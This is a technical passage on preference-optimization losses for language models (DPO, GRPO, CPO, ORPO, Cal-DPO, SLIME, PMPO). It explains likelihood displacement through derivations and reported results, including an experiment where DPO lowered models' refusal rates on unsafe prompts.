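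Pairs that differ by only a few tokens are common in some applications. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models to call software tools with the right parameters. They made each rejected response by introducing a specific error, such as a missing parameter, into a correct call. Under DPO, the log-likelihoods of both the correct and the faulty calls fell, and the gradient shrank towards zero. They switched to a loss that weights the two responses separately.

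### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

Counting different tokens is not enough for ordinary preference data, where two responses can share few words and still look similar to the model. Razin and colleagues derived a measure from hidden embeddings instead, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score. If H_w is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and H_l is the same for the rejected one, the score is

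H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This has the same form as s_w·s_l − ‖s_w‖², the quantity that must be positive for DPO to lower the chosen response's probability. The exact formula in their theory weights each pair of positions by a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions. Most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so they set every coefficient to one. Computing the score then takes one pass over the data and no training.

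They tested the score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each of the three models, they ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the order of the groups by score matched their order by change in the chosen responses' likelihood for every model. The likelihood fell most in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

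High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response that was longer than the chosen one. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Length can therefore contribute to displacement even when the responses differ in content. Dividing the score by the lengths of the responses removes most of this effect, and Razin and colleagues used the normalized score to filter data.

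### Training a model to refuse

The clearest harm occurred in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both had the same label, a general reward model picked the chosen response.

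DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result.

This probably happened because the models already refused so often. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to raise that of another, much as it had with "No" and "Never". Choosing the preferred response in these pairs at random led to similar results, which suggests that the details of the labels mattered less than the similarity of the responses. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

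When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, most of which paired a refusal with a non-refusal, DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the rates fell again. Adding a positive term to the loss on the full dataset also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Filtering removes similar pairs, but it also removes most of the pairs whose labels contain no information about refusing, because in this dataset those are largely the same pairs.

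The models in this experiment generated the responses themselves, so on-policy data does not protect against displacement. It avoids rejected responses that the model would never write, but it tends to produce pairs of similar responses, especially when the model already behaves consistently.

### Which weights preserve the chosen response?

DPO's equal weights are only one option. Chen and colleagues worked out which pairs of weights raise the chosen response, or at least keep it from falling, while they lower the rejected one. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so that s_w·s_l = ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖. The chosen response does not fall if

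d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖ ≥ 0,

and the rejected response does not rise if

d_w ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖ − d_l‖s_l‖² ≤ 0.

For positive weights and a positive ρ, dividing each inequality by d_l and by the gradient lengths gives limits on the ratio of the weights:

ρ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖s_l‖/(ρ‖s_w‖).

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely below the band and more likely above it. If ρ is zero or negative, the two gradients do not interfere, and any positive weights work.

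Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2 and ρ is 0.8. The inner product is then 1.6, and the allowed ratio runs from 1.6 to 2.5. The table shows the rates of change for several ratios, with d_l fixed at 1.

| d_w/d_l | Chosen log-likelihood | Rejected log-likelihood | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (negative term alone) | −1.6 | −4.0 | +2.4 |
| 1 (DPO) | −0.6 | −2.4 | +1.8 |
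| 1.6 | 0 | −1.44 | +1.44 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 2.5 | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| 3 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so the margin grows while both responses become less likely. At a ratio of 2, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The margin grows fastest when the chosen response gets no weight, because each unit of push on the chosen response raises its log-likelihood by 1 but raises the rejected response's by 1.6. A developer who judged training by the margin alone would therefore prefer the weights that make the chosen response least likely.

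DPO's ratio of 1 is inside the band only if the cosine ρ is no greater than the length of the shorter gradient divided by that of the longer. If the lengths are 1 and 2, ρ can be at most 0.5. If they are equal, a ratio of 1 always works. The upper limit of the band is 1/ρ² times the lower one, which is a factor of 4 when ρ is 0.5, 1.56 when it is 0.8 and 1.11 when it is 0.95. The band is therefore so narrow for very similar responses that almost any fixed ratio will fall outside it.

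SimPO's ratio is the length of the rejected response divided by the length of the chosen one. If gradients grew in proportion to the number of tokens, this ratio would be in the middle of the band. Yuan and colleagues note that SimPO should therefore cope better than DPO with pairs of very unequal length. But when they trained Mistral 7B with SimPO on summaries of Reddit posts, the average log-likelihood per token of both responses fell.

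The band describes one pair at one moment in training. The gradients change as the model learns, and training on other pairs also changes the probabilities of this pair's responses. Razin and colleagues show that additional examples can make a chosen response less likely even when their responses are quite different from it. Chen and colleagues therefore use the band to diagnose training and don't claim that it predicts exact trajectories. In their runs, losses whose ratio stayed well inside the band usually preserved the chosen response's probability, though sometimes only after an initial fall.

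### Displacement in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can have the same problem. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied it in GRPO. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a share p of the sampled answers to a question is correct, each correct answer gets the weight

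(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p))

and each wrong one gets −p/√(p(1 − p)). With six correct answers out of eight, these weights are 0.58 and −1.73. Both groups have a total weight of 3.46, one upwards and one downwards, so GRPO works like a contrast between two groups of answers.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of this contrast on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update from the original model and recorded the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers. Then they repeated the update with the weights of all wrong answers set to zero. For many questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answers rose several times as much without the wrong answers. With the wrong answers included, it often rose very little, and for a substantial share of questions in one model it fell. Deng and colleagues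 call both the decreases and the increases that are too small "lazy likelihood displacement".

The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. One question was how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong answer lists all the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token of this answer equally, including those in the steps that a correct answer also needs.

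Deng and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty on tokens in wrong answers whose hidden embeddings resemble those in correct ones. This increased the likelihood gains of the correct answers more consistently than sparing the same number of random tokens. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks changed as follows:

| Model | GRPO (%) | GRPO with reduced penalties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 11.7 | 12.7 |
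| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

All the differences are in the same direction, but they are small, and each model answered each question once. One benchmark is a competition with 30 questions, and for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one more correct answer there accounts for most of the gain.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to agents that alternate between writing and calling tools. In its analysis, the downward pull on correct actions is stronger when correct and incorrect responses are similar, as in DPO, and when the incorrect responses have a low probability, which gives their gradients more influence.

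### Does a falling likelihood matter?

The log-likelihood of a response measures only how likely the model is to write that exact wording. If the log-likelihood of a 200-token response falls by 10, the model is about 22,000 times less likely to write it word for word, but the average token is only 5% less likely. The model could still give an equally good answer in other words. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has worked well there.

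Making the chosen response more likely doesn't guarantee good answers either. Jian and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and built pairs from its correct and incorrect answers. They left out the model's most likely answer, which was not a preferred one. DPO made the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. This resembles the squeezing effect, and someone who monitored only the chosen and rejected answers would have missed it.

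The most direct evidence that a high likelihood can be unhelpful comes from Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each loss. During training, they recorded the average log-likelihood of chosen responses from a validation set. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

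Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen response nor a larger margin over the rejected one consistently went with better answers. Models with intermediate values often performed best. For both model sizes, a curve with a single bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood scored better on two tests of factual recall. Models that gave them a lower likelihood wrote more varied text, which seemed to help with unfamiliar prompts until the text became too varied. These are correlations across training runs whose settings affected more than likelihood, and the main evaluation used a reward model. They still show that maximising the chosen response's likelihood is not a safe general goal.

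Shi and colleagues also suggest how to tell when the chosen response's probability has fallen too far. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens first rose, as probability spread from the chosen response's tokens to plausible alternatives. Entropy later fell, which they interpret as a sign that other tokens had become more likely than those of the chosen response. Answer quality often began to decline at about the same point. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while the top ten tokens together lost probability, and the outputs became more random.

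Liu and colleagues list falling likelihood and excessive likelihood as related problems of DPO, and the experiments fit that view. Both occur in Deng and colleagues' results. Ignoring wrong answers made the likelihood of many correct answers rise much more, but full training this way left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with an average accuracy of 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. One competition question again accounts for about half of that difference, so the result is better read as no visible benefit from the extra likelihood than as harm.

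Chen and colleagues' 2026 results support the opposite view, at least for training runs that go badly. Their method, reward calibration, adjusts the weights during training to keep their ratio near the middle of the band. With DPO on Mistral 7B, it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary training had worked, the average rose only from 44.8 to 45.3, and with SimPO on Mistral it did not change.

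Even the large gain is hard to interpret. Without calibration, the Mistral model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, about what guessing would give. But it solved 37.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, almost the same as the 38.2% it solved with calibration. If falling likelihoods had damaged the model in general, its GSM8K score should have fallen too.

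## How are the terms added together in one loss?

Adding a positive term to the contrast is the most direct way to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely. More generally, a loss can contain all three terms, each with its own coefficient:

L = −a z_w + b z_l − c log σ(βm).

The derivatives of a sum add up, so the two weights are

d_w = a + cβσ(−βm) and d_l = b + cβσ(−βm).

The contrastive term adds the same amount to both weights. This amount shrinks as the margin grows, while a and b stay constant. Setting a and b to zero gives DPO, and setting c to zero and a equal to b gives the fixed sum of the positive and negative terms.

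Most methods set b to zero, because a constant downward push on the rejected response has the same problem as gradient ascent. They keep a above zero, so the balance of training shifts toward the chosen response over time. With a = 0.02, c = 1 and β = 0.1, the chosen weight starts at 0.070 and the rejected weight at 0.050. At a margin of 20 they are 0.032 and 0.012, and at a margin of 50 they are 0.021 and 0.001. At that point, training on this pair consists almost entirely of imitating the chosen response.

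### Six combined losses

Several research groups arrived at such sums for different reasons. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO to help a translation model avoid small mistakes. Hong and colleagues developed ORPO to replace fine-tuning and preference training with a single stage. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) added a likelihood term to DPO for problems that need step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3's developers suggested a similar addition, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* notes.

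Three other losses do more than add a plain likelihood term. DPO-Positive (Pal and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives each response its own target. *SLIME* combines a likelihood term with a limit on how far the probabilities of the rejected response's tokens can fall.

| Loss | On the chosen response | On the rejected response | Contrast | Purpose of the additions |
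|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Likelihood term | None | DPO without a reference model | Keep the model close to the best translations |
| ORPO | Likelihood term | None | Odds ratio per token | Teach the format and the preference together |
| DPO with likelihood | Likelihood term | None | DPO | Make correct reasoning more likely |
| DPO-Positive | Penalty for falling below the reference | None | DPO | Prevent displacement |
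| Cal-DPO | Squared distance from a target | Squared distance from a target | DPO with β = 1 | Fix both likelihoods as well as the gap |
| SLIME | Likelihood term | Penalty on very unlikely tokens | Gap per token, with a cut-off | Preserve fluent text |

None of the six losses contains a plain negative term. Those that make the rejected response less likely do so through a contrastive term or a target with a finite value.

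### CPO and translation

Xu and colleagues began by comparing human translations with those of ALMA-13B, a translation model, using two scoring models that need no reference translation. For translation into English, ALMA's version scored higher on 73% of sentences with one scoring model and 60% with the other. A model that imitates the human translations would therefore often learn from the worse version.

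They collected three translations of each sentence, from a person, GPT-4 and ALMA. The translation with the highest average score became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response, even if it was good. They then trained ALMA on about 22,000 sentences in ten language directions with the loss

−log σ(β(z_w − z_l)) − z_w.

Leaving out the reference model halves the memory and computation for each token. Xu and colleagues justify omitting it with a theorem that their contrast is an upper bound on DPO's loss, up to a constant, when the reference is an ideal model that gives the chosen response probability one. But such a model must give the rejected response probability zero, and the theorem then reduces to the elementary inequality −log σ(u) ≥ −u. They derive the likelihood term from a constraint that keeps the model near the ideal one. The term's coefficient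 is a free multiplier, which they set to 1.

The experiments give better support. The table shows average scores from the two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET:

| Training | From English, KIWI | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| Likelihood term alone | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
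| DPO alone | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO with likelihood | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

In translation from English, training with the likelihood term alone or DPO alone made the model slightly worse, but training with their sum raised its KIWI score by 2.1 points. In translation into English, the likelihood term alone achieved about half of CPO's gain on KIWI and 70% of its gain on XCOMET. The reference model made no visible contribution, since CPO did at least as well without it.

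The same two scorers had selected the training pairs, so the model might only have learned what they score highly. To check, Xu and colleagues trained on pairs selected by one scorer, and the other's scores improved by about as much. They also had four bilingual raters judge 400 translations from Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. The CPO model averaged 5.16, compared with 4.86 for the original model.

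The CPO paper also tests how much the rejected translation matters, by replacing it with a copy of the chosen one in which words have been deleted and swapped at random. With this change, CPO's gain on KIWI for translation from English fell from 3.1 points to 0.5. Scrambled text is easy to tell apart from a good translation, and the model apparently learns little about real translation mistakes from the contrast.

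### ORPO and the strength of the contrast

*RainbowPO* (2024) groups ORPO with CPO because both combine a likelihood term with a contrast and use no reference model. ORPO differs in how it measures the gap. It first computes P, the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and then the odds P/(1 − P). The loss is

−log P_w − λ log σ(log odds_w − log odds_l).

If P is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, their ratio is 1.5 and their odds ratio is 2.25. The odds ratio reaches a given size at a smaller gap in probability than the plain ratio does, so the contrast weakens sooner. Hong and colleagues wanted a mild contrast because the model is still learning how to hold a dialogue. When they used the plain ratio instead, the average log-probability of rejected tokens soon fell below −4, a probability under 2%. With the odds ratio, this happened only after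 the model had begun to overfit.

Before division by the lengths of the responses, the two weights are

1 + λδ/(1 − P_w) for the chosen response and λδ/(1 − P_l) for the rejected one,

where δ = odds_l/(odds_w + odds_l). If P is 0.5 for both, these weights equal 1 + λ and λ. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and tracked the log-probabilities:

| λ | Ratio of weights when P = 0.5 for both | Chosen response | Rejected response |
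|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | Rose | Did not fall |
| 0.5 | 3 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | 2 | Fell | Fell |

The disentanglement band predicts this order. But the right value of λ depends on the model and the data. With OPT-350M and the HH-RLHF conversations, λ = 1.0 lowered the probability of the rejected responses and raised that of the chosen ones about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

The λ value that moves the likelihoods correctly is also not clearly the best for every task. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the Mistral model trained with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.1 on mathematics, reasoning and extracting facts, but better on role-play and on science and humanities questions, which have no single right answer. Hong and colleagues settled on 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2.

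### Why a fixed coefficient is fragile

A well-chosen coefficient can become unsuitable during training, because the contrast fades while the likelihood term does not. The earlier pair, whose gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.6, has a band from 1.6 to 2.5. If the positive coefficient a is 1 and the contrast currently contributes s = cβσ(−βm) to both weights, the ratio of the positive weight to the negative weight is (1 + s)/s.

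| Contrast s | Ratio | Chosen log-likelihood | Rejected log-likelihood | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.20 | −3.20 | +3.00 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.40 | −0.80 | +1.20 |
| 0.5 | 3 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 0.33 | 4 | +0.80 | +0.80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 6 | +0.88 | +1.12 | −0.24 |

With s = 1, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected response less likely, as intended. Once the contrast has weakened to s = 0.2, both become more likely, and the rejected response rises faster. This shrinks the margin, which strengthens the contrast again and so limits the effect. If the gradients stayed the same, training would settle at a ratio of 4, where both responses become more likely at the same rate and the margin stops growing.

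A coefficient of 1 can also give the likelihood term very different strengths, depending on how a program computes the term. CPO's formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. With β = 0.1 and two equally likely responses, the weights on the preferred and rejected responses are 1.05 and 0.05, a ratio of 21. If a program instead averages the likelihood term over the tokens of a 30-token translation, the ratio is only 1.7.

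*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* divides its likelihood term by the length of the response. In each round, the model writes reasoning steps and answers for a set of problems, and each training pair contains one solution with a higher reward and one with a lower reward. The reference model is the model from the previous round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the likelihood term addresses a weakness of DPO, which is that a model trained with DPO can learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones without learning to write correct ones. The guide lists a coefficient of 1 for both the DPO loss and the likelihood loss in TRL, a software library for preference training.

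With these coefficients, division by length and β = 0.1, the ratio for a 200-token solution starts at 1.1 and reaches 1.4 at a margin of 20 and 8.5 at a margin of 50. The pair in the example would be inside its band only at margins between about 24 and 34. For a 20-token answer, the ratio starts at 2 and reaches 5.2 at a margin of 20. The same setting can therefore be too weak for long responses and too strong for short ones, even within one dataset.

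### A penalty that switches on

DPO-Positive avoids part of this problem by adding its penalty inside the sigmoid. Its loss, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reproduces it, is

−log σ(β(m − λ max(0, z_w^ref − z_w))).

The penalty is zero, and the loss is the same as DPO's, as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. If it becomes less likely than that, its weight is 1 + λ times the rejected response's. Both weights shrink by the same factor as the margin grows, so their ratio stays constant.

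Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-likelihood has fallen by 10 for the chosen response and by 30 for the rejected one. DPO gives both responses a weight of 0.012. With λ = 1, DPO-Positive gives the chosen response a weight of 0.054 and the rejected one 0.027. The rejected response's weight also rises because the penalty lowers the margin in the loss from 20 to 10.

This design resists any drop in the chosen response below its starting level but gives no extra push above it. Its ratio is also still fixed. In the example above, λ would have to be between 0.6 and 1.5 to bring the pair into its band, and a very similar pair might need a much narrower range.

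### A target for each response

Cal-DPO specifies how far each response should move. Let r_w = z_w − z_w^ref and r_l = z_l − z_l^ref be the changes in log-likelihood since the start, so that m = r_w − r_l. The loss is

−log σ(m) + (r_w − 1/(2β))² + (r_l + 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.1, the targets are +5 and −5, which would make the chosen response about 150 times more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. The weights are

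d_w = σ(−m) + 1/β − 2r_w and d_l = σ(−m) + 1/β + 2r_l.

Both start at 10.5, and 10 of that comes from the squared terms. The contrast inherited from DPO is thus a small part of the loss. Some algebra shows what replaces it, because the two squared terms add up to

½(m − 1/β)² + ½(r_w + r_l)².

The first part is half of an IPO loss with a target margin of 1/β. The second part grows when both log-likelihoods drift in the same direction, which a purely contrastive loss does not measure. If the chosen response has fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 15, the margin is 10, and an IPO loss with a target of 10 has no gradient. Cal-DPO still pushes both responses up, with weights of about 20 and −20.

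However, the targets are the same for every pair, and some answers cannot reach them. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model can gain at most 0.69 in log-likelihood, so a target of +5 keeps pushing its probability towards 1.

Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell below its starting value, while under Cal-DPO it kept rising. Accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K was 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise formatting instructions, the scores were 3.2%, 10.5% and 21.7%, in the same order.

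They also trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences and asked GPT-4 to compare its output with the chosen responses in the data:

| Loss | Summaries, win rate (%) | Dialogue, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| DPO with likelihood | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 58.8 | 57.9 |
| CPO | 58.9 | 63.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 59.4 | 64.6 |

Adding the likelihood term made DPO worse on both tasks, but CPO, which also has one, did better than DPO. Whether a loss has a positive term therefore doesn't predict the result by itself.

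### SLIME and the tokens of the rejected response

To protect the harmless tokens in a rejected response, SLIME adds a penalty with the opposite sign to a negative term. For each token of the rejected response with probability p, the penalty is

0.1 × softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5, with softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u),

and the loss averages it over the tokens. The penalty is small for likely tokens and grows quickly for unlikely ones. It pushes up the log-probability of a token at 50% with a strength of only 0.03, but that of a token at 1% with a strength of 1.5.

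The downward push comes from SLIME's contrast. Let Δ be the average log-likelihood per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The contrastive term is

max(0, 1.5 − Δ) × σ(−2.5(Δ − 1)).

When Δ is zero, the contrastive term lowers the probability of the rejected response with a strength of about 1.2. The upward and downward forces on a rejected token then balance when its probability is about 1.6%, and below that probability, the loss raises it. When Δ reaches 1.5, the contrastive term stops having any effect, and the penalty and the likelihood term, which has a coefficient of 0.1, raise the probability of both responses.

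The paper trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. SLIME scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench for all three, but on Arena-Hard DPO was ahead for Llama 3.2, with 11.1 to 9.7. The paper also removed one part of the loss at a time for Gemma 3:

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIME | 6.15 | 13.1 |
| Without the likelihood term | 5.21 | 11.1 |
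| Without the penalty on unlikely tokens | 5.74 | 12.1 |
| Without the sigmoid factor | 5.80 | 11.2 |
| Without the cut-off | 5.90 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 5.15 | 11.8 |

The likelihood term mattered most, and without it the model was about as good as one trained with DPO. The evidence for the penalty on unlikely tokens is weaker. With exponents of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 instead of 2.5, the MT-Bench scores were 5.70, 5.86, 5.76 and 5.66, close to the 5.74 without any penalty. The scores go up and down with no clear pattern, as they would if much of the difference were noise. Each setting had one training run, and the Arena-Hard scores have an uncertainty of about one point.

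### Adding a stronger penalty

A student's 2025 course project added a negative term to DPO. When the model gave the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one, the term lowered the likelihood of a third response, the reference model's most likely answer. The student tried the term as gradient ascent, an unlikelihood loss and a penalty inside DPO's sigmoid, all on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters.

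A reward model scored the resulting answers higher than the starting model's in 89% to 90% of comparisons, compared with 76% for DPO alone. Unlikelihood training followed by ordinary DPO reached 98%. The best coefficient was 10 for gradient ascent and 0.1 for the other two penalties, so here too the best value depended heavily on the form of the term.

This is a student report on one small model, with a reward model as the only judge. The evaluation may also favour the method, because the opponent was the same model whose top answers the loss penalised. Nobody had labelled those answers as bad. A model can rank two other responses wrongly and still have a good answer of its own, and this loss would make that answer less likely.

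### The losses compared on the same data

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* compared three of the combined losses with DPO on Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with and without the correction for length:

| Training | Corrected (%) | Uncorrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 |
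| Cal-DPO | 4.56 | 7.45 |
| DPO with likelihood | 4.25 | 8.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53 | 4.04 |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, filtered by CHES score | 8.13 | 13.91 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 |

All three additions removed most of DPO's gain, and the uncorrected win rates fell below the starting model's. This contradicts Xiao and colleagues' results for Cal-DPO. The comparison has clear weaknesses, though. The paper proposes a rival method, MixDPO, and gives no coefficients for the three losses. Its team trained the models for the three additions but used a DPO model that SimPO's developers had already tuned and released.

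MixDPO also uses a likelihood term, but only on the pairs with the closest quality scores, about a tenth of the data. It first applies DPO to pairs whose scores differ clearly, then fine-tunes on the chosen responses of the closest pairs. Raising the threshold so that about half of the pairs went to fine-tuning lowered the corrected win rate from 14.4% to 3.8%. UltraFeedback's chosen responses are not good enough to imitate on a large scale. This may also explain why a likelihood term on every pair did badly on UltraFeedback but well in translation, where the chosen response was the best of three strong candidates.

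The choice of test matters as well. Both papers evaluated DPO and CPO models trained on UltraFeedback on GSM8K and on the science questions in ARC:

| Starting model | GSM8K, DPO (%) | GSM8K, CPO (%) | ARC, DPO (%) | ARC, CPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (Xiao and colleagues) | 21.8 | 33.1 | 61.3 | 57.0 |
| Mistral 7B (*Small-Margin Preferences*) | 30.5 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (*Small-Margin Preferences*) | 52.5 | 54.5 | 61.7 | 57.5 |

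CPO did better at mathematics and worse on science questions in all three cases. Zephyr is a version of Mistral 7B, so the first two rows are not independent, and the two-point difference for Llama 3 is small. CPO also lacks DPO's reference model, so the likelihood term may not be the only cause. The mathematics results do fit Hong and colleagues' finding that a stronger contrast hurt mathematics and helped open-ended conversation. A developer who tunes the coefficient on one kind of task may therefore choose a poor value for another.

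## Can the positive and negative terms work without pairs?

A single response can have a positive or a negative term, but a contrastive term needs two responses. When responses are labeled individually, the good and bad examples may come from different prompts and in very unequal numbers. Training on such data raises two problems. The negative term can damage the model unless something prevents it, and a label on one response lacks some of the information in a pair.

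### What a pair cancels

The derivation of DPO relied on the constant β log Z(x) cancelling when both responses answer the same prompt. This constant is larger for prompts that the reference model already answers well.

Suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a bad one 0, and β is 0.5. The reference model gives a good answer to an easy prompt 90% of the time and to a hard prompt 10% of the time. The table shows the factor by which the best model multiplies the probability of each kind of answer:

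| Prompt | β log Z(x) | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 4.51 | 0.61 |

On both prompts, the factor for good answers is 7.4 times the factor for bad ones, and training on pairs requires only this ratio. A thumbs-up on one answer does not show whether that answer should become 9% more likely or 4.5 times as likely. The right increase depends on how well the reference model already does on the prompt, which a method without pairs has to estimate or ignore.

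### PMPO: accepted samples, rejected samples and a KL term

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, keep the positive and negative terms separate and add a penalty for leaving the reference model. Their method, PMPO, maximises

α E_accepted[log π(y | x)] − (1 − α) E_rejected[log π(y | x)] − β D_KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The constant α sets the balance between accepted and rejected samples. The method can train on accepted samples alone (α = 1) or rejected samples alone (α = 0).

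The derivation starts from the aim of making good responses as probable as possible. Let g(y) be the probability that response y is good, and G the share of the reference model's responses that are good. The method first builds an improved target distribution,

q(y) = π_ref(y) g(y) / G,

and then trains the model to imitate it by maximising Σ q(y) log π(y). If every response is simply good or bad, q is the reference model with the bad responses removed. Imitating q then means fine-tuning on the accepted samples, which is the first term.

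The other two terms come from writing the same target with the probability of being bad, b(y) = 1 − g(y):

Σ q(y) log π(y) = (1/G) [Σ π_ref(y) log π(y) − Σ π_ref(y) b(y) log π(y)].

The first sum in the brackets is −D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. The second is the average log-likelihood of the rejected responses multiplied by B, the share of responses that are bad. Dividing everything by B/G leaves

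−E_rejected[log π(y | x)] − (1/B) D_KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The rejected samples specify what to remove from the reference model, and the KL term preserves the rest. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one in reinforcement learning. Apart from a constant, it equals the fine-tuning loss on the reference model's responses, so learning "only" from rejected responses still involves a positive term on unlabelled text.

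The three-answer model shows the effect of β. Its answers have reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If only the second is bad, B is 0.3, so the derivation gives β = 3.33, and the best model has probabilities of 0.29, 0 and 0.71. Imitating the two good answers would give the same result. With β = 5, the bad answer keeps a probability of 0.125. When β is below 3.33, the objective has no maximum, because it keeps improving as the bad answer's probability approaches zero.

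The correct β differs between prompts, but PMPO uses one value for all of them. The experiments with rejected samples alone used β = 2, which is right when half of the reference model's responses are bad. It would be far too low for the earlier squeezing example, where the rejected answer had a probability of 0.01, the favourite had 0.80, and the derivation gives β = 100. If training kept penalising that one answer with β = 2, the favourite would end up with nearly all the probability. The KL term reliably protects against this only if the rejected samples come from the reference model in their natural proportions.

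Abdolmaleki and colleagues also compare PMPO's penalty with the squared term in IPO. For responses sampled from the reference model, IPO penalises the variance of the change in log-likelihood, while PMPO penalises the average fall. If every sampled response's log-likelihood drops by 30, the variance stays the same but the average fall grows by 30, so only PMPO penalises the shared drop.

### Accepted only, rejected only and both

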